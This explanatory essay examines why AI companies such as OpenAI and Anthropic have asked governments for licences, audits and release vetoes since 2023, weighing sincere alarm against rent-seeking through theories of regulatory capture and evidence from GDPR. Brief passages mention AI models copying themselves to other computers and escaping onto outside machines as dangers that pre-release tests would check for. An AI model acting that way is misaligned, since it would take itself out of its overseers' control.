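# Bootleggers, Baptists and mixed motives: why AI companies ask to be regulated

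## What AI companies have asked governments for since 2023

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have repeatedly asked governments to regulate them. In May 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. In 2026 its competitor Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked for a law that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. Between those requests, both companies opposed or hesitated over milder rules. Economists and political scientists have several theories of why an industry would ask for rules. The best known is Bruce Yandle's, which holds that a regulation lasts when moral campaigners and people who profit from it both support it.

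The requests are puzzling because companies usually resist regulation, which costs them money and limits what they can sell. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, quotes Senator Dick Durbin as saying he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". He added that many senators had built careers on the idea that the economy thrives when government stays away. When Durbin asked Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, what had changed, she answered that public trust is the company's "license to operate". Her reason is both public-spirited and commercial, since customers who distrust AI will not buy it.

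### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes frontier models as the large general systems that can handle the most complex tasks. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve, so a rule for "frontier" models covers different products each year unless its text sets a fixed threshold.

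The companies cite three main dangers. A model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out or assist cyberattacks, or act on its own in ways its makers cannot stop, for instance by copying itself to other computers. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other AI executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

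Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. If a chatbot helps a stranger build a weapon, the victims are neither the company nor its paying customer, so neither has enough reason to pay for prevention. This is the textbook case for regulation. But regulation can also create entry barriers, which make it hard for new firms to start competing, and rents, which are profits above what a competitive market would allow. A city that caps the number of taxi permits creates an entry barrier, and the extra fares that permit holders can then charge are a rent.

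Five kinds of measure come up again and again:

- A licence is a permission that a company must hold before it builds or releases a model, and that an agency can take away.
- A transparency duty obliges a developer to publish its safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. The developer still decides what to release.
- Outside testing brings in assessors who do not work for the developer. In the strict version, a model that fails stays off the market.
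- A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no statute behind it.
- Preemption is the overriding of state laws by a federal law. It can replace many sets of rules with one strong set, or with almost nothing, depending on what the federal law contains.

### Altman's licensing proposal, May 2023

Altman (2023) made a cautious request in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He called regulation of AI "essential" and suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain threshold of capabilities, with testing inside and outside the company before release. He went further at the hearing, when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts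 and safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One such test would check whether a model can replicate itself and escape onto outside computers.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line would fall. Altman replied that the easiest measure would be the computing power used to make a model, with a threshold that regulators could raise or lower as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which is harder to write but more accurate, and gave two impromptu examples, the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

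Altman repeatedly asked for lighter treatment of start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers, and told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google". A company that only wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork would not ask for that exemption. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wanted regulation to hold back competitors, but does not remove it, because a challenger that grew large enough to threaten OpenAI at the frontier would also need a licence.

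Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of the time. OpenAI was therefore asking Congress, which had failed for years to regulate social media, for a duty that would fall mostly on products the company did not yet sell. OpenAI risked little by making this request, but someone who sincerely believed that the serious danger lay ahead would have asked for the same thing.

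The other witnesses had reservations. Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, but none for the technology itself. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary and that "some" tools might need a licence. Later, under questioning from Senator Cory Booker, she accepted that Congress might work towards a specialised agency. IBM thus never endorsed OpenAI's version of the request. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, backed an agency and a safety review like the one for new drugs. He also warned of regulatory capture, a concern throughout the debate, in which rules appear to address the problem but change little and burden newcomers so heavily that "only the big players can do it". Altman himself had just listed excessive burdens on small companies among the dangers.

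Kennedy also asked Altman about money. Altman said that he held no equity in OpenAI and that his pay covered health insurance. If so, he stood to gain little directly from any rent a licence might create, though OpenAI's investors and staff with a stake in the profits could gain a good deal.

Other large developers soon backed the general idea. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who compared an AI licence to a driving licence that reckless drivers lose. He also quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who called AI too important not to regulate and "too important not to regulate well". Smith was asking for a licence, while Pichai's statement is compatible with almost any rule, including a very light one.

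### The White House commitments, July 2023

Congress created no agency, but on 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises at the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and to self-replication. They agreed to share safety information with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-made images and sound, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate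 change.

Some of these promises required little that the companies did not already want to do. They promised to treat model weights as core intellectual property, but they already had reason to protect them because weights are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. The eighth promise was to build AI, which was already their business. Outside red-teaming and public reports on a model's dangers are more demanding, because they cost money and can embarrass the company that pays for them.

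The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models was notable. The lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023) concluded that probably no one could enforce the commitments directly, because they were neither a statute nor a regulation. The companies intended them to last until binding rules on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards such rules.

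### The turn against binding rules, 2024 and 2025

The first serious test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest developers of a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says large parts of the technology sector fought the bill as hard as they could. It also says Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. Anthropic first opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill.

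The AI Now Institute explains the reversal as companies following Washington, supporting regulation while the government did and dropping the idea when power moved towards deregulation. That fits 2025 well, but it fits the fight over SB 1047 less well, because OpenAI's opposition and Anthropic's letter both date from August 2024, before Donald Trump won back the presidency. A simpler explanation is that companies find it harder to support a specific bill, with duties and a date, than a general proposal. A company may want a rule in principle and sincerely object to each draft, or it may praise rules in principle because no draft is near, and the opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with either.

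In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate alongside Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the computing firm CoreWeave. He told senators to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his proposal two years earlier. Part of the contrast came from the senators, who had focused mainly on safety in 2023.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day produce biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but could not see what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a law written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore backed transparency requirements first, to gather evidence for stricter rules. In 2025 and early 2026 it supported state transparency laws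 and argued for a federal standard. This reasoning is coherent and explains the hedged letter on SB 1047, but it does little to justify OpenAI's request for licences. If uncertainty was a reason to wait in 2024, it was a stronger reason in May 2023, when Altman made that request.

### The renewed requests of 2026

In the same essay, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was time to stop waiting. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyberattack abilities, he wrote, could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He now wanted frontier models to be technically tested and audited, as aircraft are, and wanted government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

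On 12 September Amodei called for pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast AI capabilities advance. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Three days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Washington was in less of a hurry. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. In 2023, too, executives had asked for binding rules and then made voluntary commitments within months.

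On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the requests came again, and they differed a good deal in how much they would bind:

- Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access inside a company), and give the government authority to stop training or releases. Only a legal mandate, he argued, could make every company comply.
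- Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold.
- Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.
- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

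A regulator could start drafting rules from the first of these, and perhaps from the second. Hassabis and Suleyman supported control and regulation in general, but VandeHei and Allen don't report either man asking Congress to impose a specific duty on his own company.

The list of supporters is also shorter than it was. Meta and Amazon both signed the commitments of July 2023, but VandeHei and Allen name no one from either company among those who asked for rules in late 2026. OpenAI first asked for licences, then warned against regulation, and now asks for binding limits. Anthropic's requests have grown from disclosure to a government veto over releases, though it started from a more cautious position than OpenAI's. Few outside the companies have welcomed the latest requests. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were coolly received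 outside Anthropic, and Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after his September essay.

### Sincere alarm or self-interest

VandeHei and Allen take the executives at their word. They write that the people who build these systems do not trust themselves or one another to control them in an open race, and that "maybe we should believe them". Some of the companies' conduct supports this. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Delay costs money when companies are competing for customers, and Anthropic delayed without a law that would have held back its competitors too.

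Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the same column and added that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position and block new competitors". David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, argued that regulation could have this effect because audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company with a single family of models can afford but the many firms that make small custom models cannot. His objection is strongest against a rule that doesn't exempt small developers, and Altman had asked for such an exemption in 2023.

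Alarm about AI does not easily explain, on its own, why OpenAI asked for licences in 2023 and lobbied against a lighter bill the next year. Nor does a plan to shut out competitors, on its own, explain Anthropic's six-week delay. Yandle suspects that Altman's proposed licence would shelter OpenAI's market, but allows that the appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" His theory does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what happens when a rule has both moral and commercial support. The economic theories of regulation allow for both motives at once, in an industry or in a single company.

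## Regulatory capture and the economic theory of regulation

The simplest account of why governments regulate is the public-interest theory, which holds that they do so to correct externalities and other market failures. If this theory is right, AI companies' wishes would have little effect on whether governments required a licence for frontier AI. Economists began to doubt the theory when they measured what regulation had done for the public. ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes one such study, in which George Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulating American electricity utilities had lowered prices for consumers.

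### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". He analysed regulation as a good with supply and demand. Some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry they cover, but he regarded these as exceptions that the same theory could explain.

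Industries seek regulation because the state has the power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers want margarine suppressed) or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public about $5 billion a year. The oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it would have had to share the money with every new refinery. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Airlines had done so through the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

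Politicians supply regulation, and Stigler had to explain why a democracy would grant favours that cost the public more than the industry gains. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million consumers to ten companies. Each consumer loses a dollar, too little to justify the trouble of finding out about the rule. Each company gains $10 million and can easily pay for lobbyists and campaign donations. Elections do little to correct this, because citizens vote for representatives who decide on hundreds of matters, and a vote counts the same however much the voter knows about trucking. The companies therefore outbid the public, even when the public's total loss is larger, because few consumers have enough at stake to organise against them.

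Stigler did not think industries got exactly what they wanted from regulation. He thought that procedures cause delay, outsiders get a say, and small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The oil quotas, for example, gave the smallest refiners the largest allowance relative to their size. In 2023 Altman asked that start-ups be spared the licence. This is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks, because Stigler would have expected small firms to win a concession like this from any licensing law, whatever the large firms intended.

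### Trucks and licensed trades

Stigler's main test of his theory used state limits on truck weight. By the early 1930s every American state restricted the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Limits meant only to protect roads would depend on the condition of the roads, while limits shaped by interest groups would also depend on the strength of farmers, who wanted heavy trucks, and of railways, which did not.

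He compared the states' limits with three measures: the number of trucks per thousand of the farm population, the average length of a railway haul, and the share of highways with a high-grade surface. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so railways with long hauls faced less competition from them. All three measures were statistically significant and had the expected sign. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers had more of them, where railways had longer hauls and where roads were better. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Road damage seems unlikely to explain that difference.

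The result for road quality, however, is what the public-interest theory would predict, since good roads can bear heavier trucks. Stigler conceded that causation might run the other way, because a state with more use for trucks may build better roads. His regression therefore shows that private interests affected the limits, but not that the public interest had no effect.

The evidence on occupational licensing is weaker. Stigler looked at when states began to license trades such as barbering and dentistry. He expected a trade to win licensing sooner where its members were numerous and concentrated in cities, since they would have more votes and could organise more easily. The dates only loosely supported this. A critical essay in ProMarket calls his statistics crude, points out that two short case studies can hardly represent regulation in general, and notes that Stigler himself claimed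 only a "modicum" of evidence. His article has lasted because of its argument about organised and unorganised groups, which is more persuasive than his data.

### Peltzman's regulator and the price of support

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, put the argument in mathematical form in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) and changed its conclusion. His regulator sets a price to win as much political support as possible from everyone, rather than mostly serving the highest bidder, as Stigler's does.

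Call the price p, the industry's profit π and the regulator's support M(p, π). Support falls when the price rises, because consumers resent it, and increases with profit, because the industry rewards its friends. Profit in turn depends on the price and on production costs c, so π = f(p, c). The regulator cannot hand the industry more profit without raising the price, and stops raising it when one more small increase would lose as much support among consumers as it wins from the industry:

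−M_p = M_π · f_p

M_p is the rate at which support changes as price rises, and it is negative. M_π is the rate at which support changes as profit rises, and f_p is the rate at which profit changes as price rises.

At the monopoly price, profit is already at its maximum, so f_p is zero. A small cut from there costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers, so a regulator who wants support will always make it. At the competitive price, the industry earns no rent, and a small increase adds a lot to its profit. The regulator will allow the increase as long as the added profit wins more support than the higher price loses. The chosen price then lies between the competitive and monopoly prices.

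In an invented example, customers buy 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 2 to make. Competition would drive the price to 2, with no profit. A monopolist would charge 6 and earn 16. If a price rise of one loses the regulator as much support as four units of profit win, the regulator chooses a price of 4, and the industry earns 12. The industry gets three quarters of the monopoly profit from half of the monopoly price increase. Raising the price from 4 to 6 would add only 4 in profit and lose the regulator more support than it won. Consumers therefore get a price below the monopoly level, even though they are badly organised in this model.

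The same reasoning can apply to safety as well as prices. A politician who depends on both AI companies and a worried public is unlikely to pass either the companies' ideal law or the strictest one available. Both groups could be better off than they would be with no law, so evidence that a company gained from an AI law would not show that the public lost.

In a retrospective quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later wrote that capture theory seems to fit trucking and occupational licences but soon ran into problems, because rules on health, safety and above all the environment were multiplying just as Stigler published. Those rules are difficult to explain as something the regulated industries obtained for their own benefit. The distinction matters for AI because the companies have asked for both types of regulation. The licence Altman proposed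 in 2023 would have controlled entry, like a trucking permit. The transparency duties that Anthropic backed in 2025 are closer to environmental reporting, and a mandatory test before release has features of both.

### What has to be shown before anyone alleges capture

People use "regulatory capture" to describe anything from bribery to friendly contact between regulators and companies. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define it more strictly, as the process or result by which regulation, in law or in application, is consistently or repeatedly steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. A single bad decision does not meet this definition, nor does agency incompetence that happens to benefit the industry.

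They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a completely new agency and policy. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the rules worse, but the public still gains from having them. Repeal therefore makes sense under strong capture but would do harm under weak capture.

Corrosive capture is defined by the direction in which an industry pushes regulation, not by the degree of capture. An industry practises it by getting rules softened, delayed or left unenforced, so that regulation is weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Stigler's industries obtained rules that kept rivals out, such as licences, but a company seeking corrosive capture does not need them because it wants to be left alone.

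Carpenter argues that anyone who alleges capture must do three things. They must say what the public interest would have required, in terms that others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they must show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) draw on Carpenter in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to warn that a rule's matching one group's wishes does not prove that the group captured it.

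By this standard, OpenAI's 2023 request for a licensing agency was not capture, whatever its motive, because Congress created no agency and no policy changed. The defeat of California's SB 1047 is a better candidate, because the lobbying and the veto are both on record. Anyone calling it capture would still have to show that the bill served the public and that the lobbying accounted for much of the governor's decision. Anthropic's hedged letter in the bill's favour also suggests that the industry was not united.

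### What researchers have found in AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which kind of capture experts feared. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. They define capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition, theirs does not mention intent.

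Most interviewees did not think that US policy was already captured. They mainly feared corrosive capture, in the form of weak rules, exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation or no rules at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps newcomers out. That argument is still more convincing, at least for companies that want to compete at the frontier.

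The experts interviewed also gave several explanations for why a company would ask for rules. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that large firms want their existing practices written into law, so that competitors have to catch up while they spend nothing more. A third thought companies support rules when a rival is doing something unpopular, and a fourth thought sincere support can be "accidentally or purposely co-opted" by more selfish actors. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a public request is poor evidence of what a company's lobbyists are doing, which would help explain OpenAI's reversal over SB 1047.

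As for methods, interviewees cited agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They cited direct advocacy in 13, the influence of company money on universities in 10, and the control of information in 9. Agenda-setting is hard to detect by Carpenter's standard because it happens before there is a draft law to compare with the public interest. The public interest is also disputed. Nearly all the interviewees said AI regulation should prevent harm, but they named 14 different goals in total and disagreed about the rest.

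These opinions came from a small, non-random group and concerned a country that then had no law on general-purpose AI to enforce. They are good evidence of what informed outsiders expected in early 2024, but not of how often companies succeeded, and they predate the requests of 2026.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and funding research, and searched 100 news articles for them. Twenty-five articles came from a collection they had built while studying capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the time of the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. The researchers found 249 instances, most commonly involving attempts to shape public debate, followed by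 breaches or contested readings of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

The count of 249 is a limited measure of regulatory capture. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 articles they agreed on no mechanism before discussing it. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample, probably more because of what Reuters reports than how much companies lobby. The count includes breaches of copyright law, which fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition because breaking the law does not in itself steer a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent or causes of capture.

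The study is more useful for the arguments it collected. In 49 of the articles, someone justified the industry's position, most often by saying that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Others appealed to the national interest or competitiveness, or said that rules should wait until the technology had matured. These are arguments for fewer, later or looser rules. None of the 27 mechanisms specifically covers the case Stigler would have looked for first, in which an established company asks for demanding licensing rules to keep others out.

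Public comments on proposed federal policies give a rare view of what companies tell officials in writing. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI consultations and found that businesses were not overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against one specific channel of capture, but supplying less evidence does not necessarily mean having less influence. Earlier research on other federal rules found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on the final text. Written comments also leave out the private meetings and dinners that Wei's interviewees described.

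### Safety rules as the prize and as the excuse

Stigler's worry persists in the debate over AI. Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, the reasons are technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large firms. All three fit the older theory, because complexity makes officials depend on the companies for knowledge, high stakes make it awkward to oppose anything labelled a safety measure, and a handful of firms can organise far more easily than hundreds.

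Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws the strongest practical conclusion from this line of thought. He would leave most new technology to general law on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which courts can adapt case by case. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because they gain a lot from a badly designed restriction while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else. His argument is persuasive where a harm is limited and a court can put it right afterwards, but much less so for the dangers that the AI companies cite, because no company could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. His advice also assumes that capture of new rules will usually be strong in Carpenter and Moss's sense. If capture is weak, the public is still better off with an imperfect rule than with none.

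Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, fear the reverse, that companies use the language and tools of safety to avoid binding rules. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law, and they place safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, in the second group. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model reaches this level of danger, we will add these safeguards", but also describe the science of testing as "nascent", too young to support detailed legislation. OpenAI used the word in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Amodei used it in Anthropic's response to SB 1047 as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Governments then pay for more research into testing, which makes the voluntary promises look more scientific and allows binding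 law to be delayed.

Both halves of the companies' position can be true, because a test may be good enough to prompt a precaution inside a company but too unreliable for a court to use in deciding whether a company has broken the law. Yew and Judge allow that safety techniques may protect people, and they offer a conceptual analysis with examples without trying to measure effects. In their example from Europe, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. On Carpenter's account, a rule that matches a company's request does not by itself establish capture.

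Amodei stopped arguing that the science was immature in June 2026, although Congress had still passed no law. If Anthropic had made that argument in 2024 only to delay legislation, it would probably have kept making it for as long as it worked. The change is therefore some evidence that Anthropic was not just stalling. It does not show that the earlier delay was harmless, or explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

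Most researchers who study AI and capture worry about too little regulation, while Stigler set out to explain why an industry would want more. They worry about this partly because AI companies' lobbying has so far helped to defeat or soften rules, and no company has yet obtained a federal licence that would protect it from competitors. A company that publicly asks for strict rules may still gain from them, but Stigler's theory is about whole industries and doesn't predict which companies would gain, even though a licence that costs every developer the same amount could protect one and ruin another.

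## How a company can profit from a rule that binds it

Whether a developer gains from a licence or a mandatory test depends largely on what the rule does to other companies. The rule may drive competitors away, stop a race that was hurting everyone in it, or protect the company from something worse. Each of these commercial motives would lead a company to ask for a different law, so the details of a request give some indication of the motive behind it.

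### Raising rivals' costs

A company can try to ruin a competitor by cutting prices, but it then loses money on every sale, and if it is the larger of the two, it loses money faster than the competitor. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described a cheaper method, which is to raise the competitor's costs. A competitor with higher costs sells less, so the company can raise its price or take over customers straight away, even if the competitor stays in the market.

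A company can use regulation to raise its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. The method can also work when the dominant company pays a good deal. They cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the Pennington case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs for every American coal company. Small firms suffered most because they relied more on labour, while the dominant firms relied more on machinery.

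Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors that accept the market price. The dominant company gains if the rule lifts the price it can charge for its existing output by more than it lifts its own average cost:

ΔMC_F / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) · ε_S)) > ΔAC_D

The left side is the rise in price. ΔMC_F is the increase in the small competitors' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC_D is the increase in the dominant company's average cost. σ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities ε and ε_S measure how strongly customers' purchases and the small competitors' output, respectively, respond to price.

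Suppose the dominant company has 60% of the market, ε is 0.5 and ε_S is 1.25. The denominator is then 2, so a rule that adds $2 to the competitors' cost per unit raises the price by $1. The dominant company profits as long as the rule costs it less than $1 per unit. If customers had no alternative and bought the same amount at any price, ε would be zero and the price would rise by the full $2.

Safety rules for AI work a little differently, because an audit costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so competitors who stay in the market have no new reason to raise prices. The dominant company gains only if some of them leave or never enter. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, point out that a company decides whether to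 enter based on average cost.

In an invented example, two established AI companies compete with two newer ones, and a new law requires each to spend $30 million a year on compliance. The newer companies each make a profit of $20 million a year, so they would lose $10 million a year under the law, and they leave the market. With less competition, prices rise and each established company takes in an extra $45 million a year. After paying for compliance, each is $15 million a year better off, even though the law applies equally to all four companies.

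If lawmakers exempt small firms, the newer companies stay in the market, prices do not rise, and each established company loses $30 million. A company that wants to profit from the rule should therefore oppose such an exemption, or at least insist on a size threshold low enough that the rule still covers the competitors it fears.

In 2023, Altman asked senators to spare start-ups and open-source projects. This counts against rent-seeking more than Stigler's argument about small firms' political influence would suggest, because Altman gave up the part of the rule that would have made his company money. This isn't conclusive, since a start-up that grew into a real threat would lose the exemption. But compliance costs are a serious obstacle mainly for companies well below the frontier, which are the ones Altman wanted to exempt.

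Salop and colleagues also asked what it would cost to obtain such a rule when the losers can fight back. In the example, the two newer companies would together pay up to $40 million a year to stop the law, while the two established companies would gain only $30 million from it, so the law would fail if the highest bidder decided the outcome. The established companies would do better to act before rivals enter. A company that has already sunk money into a business will fight hard to keep it, while one still deciding whether to enter can invest elsewhere. Salop and colleagues therefore call shutting out newcomers a "better buy" than constraining existing firms.

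If a company is rent-seeking, we would expect it to ask for barriers to entry before the competitors those barriers would exclude exist to object. OpenAI's 2023 request for a licensing requirement aimed at future systems fits this prediction well, but it also fits sincere concern.

Under this theory, it is easier to rule out rent-seeking as a motive than to prove it. Salop and colleagues argue that rent-seeking cannot explain a rule that could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and create rents. But a rule that does create rents may still correct a market failure and leave consumers better off, and in 1984 they found little decisive evidence that rent-seeking alone explained environmental, food or drug regulation. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* complains that established AI companies often write the rules themselves, which results in "well-meaning guardrails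 that double as moats". Even if that is right, rules that shield these companies from competition can still be real safeguards.

### Did the EU's data protection law help the largest companies?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful test of how compliance costs affect competition. Since 25 May 2018, it has applied to companies of any size, based anywhere, that handle EU residents' personal data. The maximum fine for a large company is 4% of its global revenue.

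Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly checked more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made the researchers appear to be in France. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook accounting for much of the increase.

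By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall. But in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether the large suppliers made more money. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, and the rebound may have happened partly because websites discovered that nobody was enforcing the law. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, which makes the long-run effect hard to isolate.

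The rise in concentration did not depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused it. A website that drops suppliers to reduce its legal risk has reason to keep the ones it trusts to comply. A hospital choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer that has passed a government audit to one that the law exempts. A size threshold would then spare small developers the cost of the audit, but they could still lose customers to companies that had passed it.

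Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews several other studies that find lasting damage to smaller and newer firms. In the British industries that the data regulator scrutinised most, market entry fell by 12% and exit rose by 13% relative to other industries. The number of venture capital deals for EU technology firms fell by 26%. A study of nearly 267,000 European and American firms found a smaller effect on profits, with no significant change in margins overall and a 1.9% reduction in the industries that use the most data.

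In *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the departure of about a third of the apps to the GDPR, and found that the entry of new ones fell by half. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, objects in its discussion paper *GDPR* (2025) that this result reflects Google's actions in its own store, and that researchers often cannot separate a law's effects from those of large companies acting on its behalf. This is a fair objection to blaming the text of the law, but it is less reassuring about competition, because a law that leads a dominant company to clear out its own store may well harm small developers.

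Estimates have also changed between versions of the same study. In an early version, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Frey and Presidente estimated that profits fell by 8% on average and by almost twice as much at small technology firms. CNIL, citing the 2024 version, reports that technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1% and their sales did not fall. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in making it look affordable, but it too accepts that large companies find the law easier to comply with.

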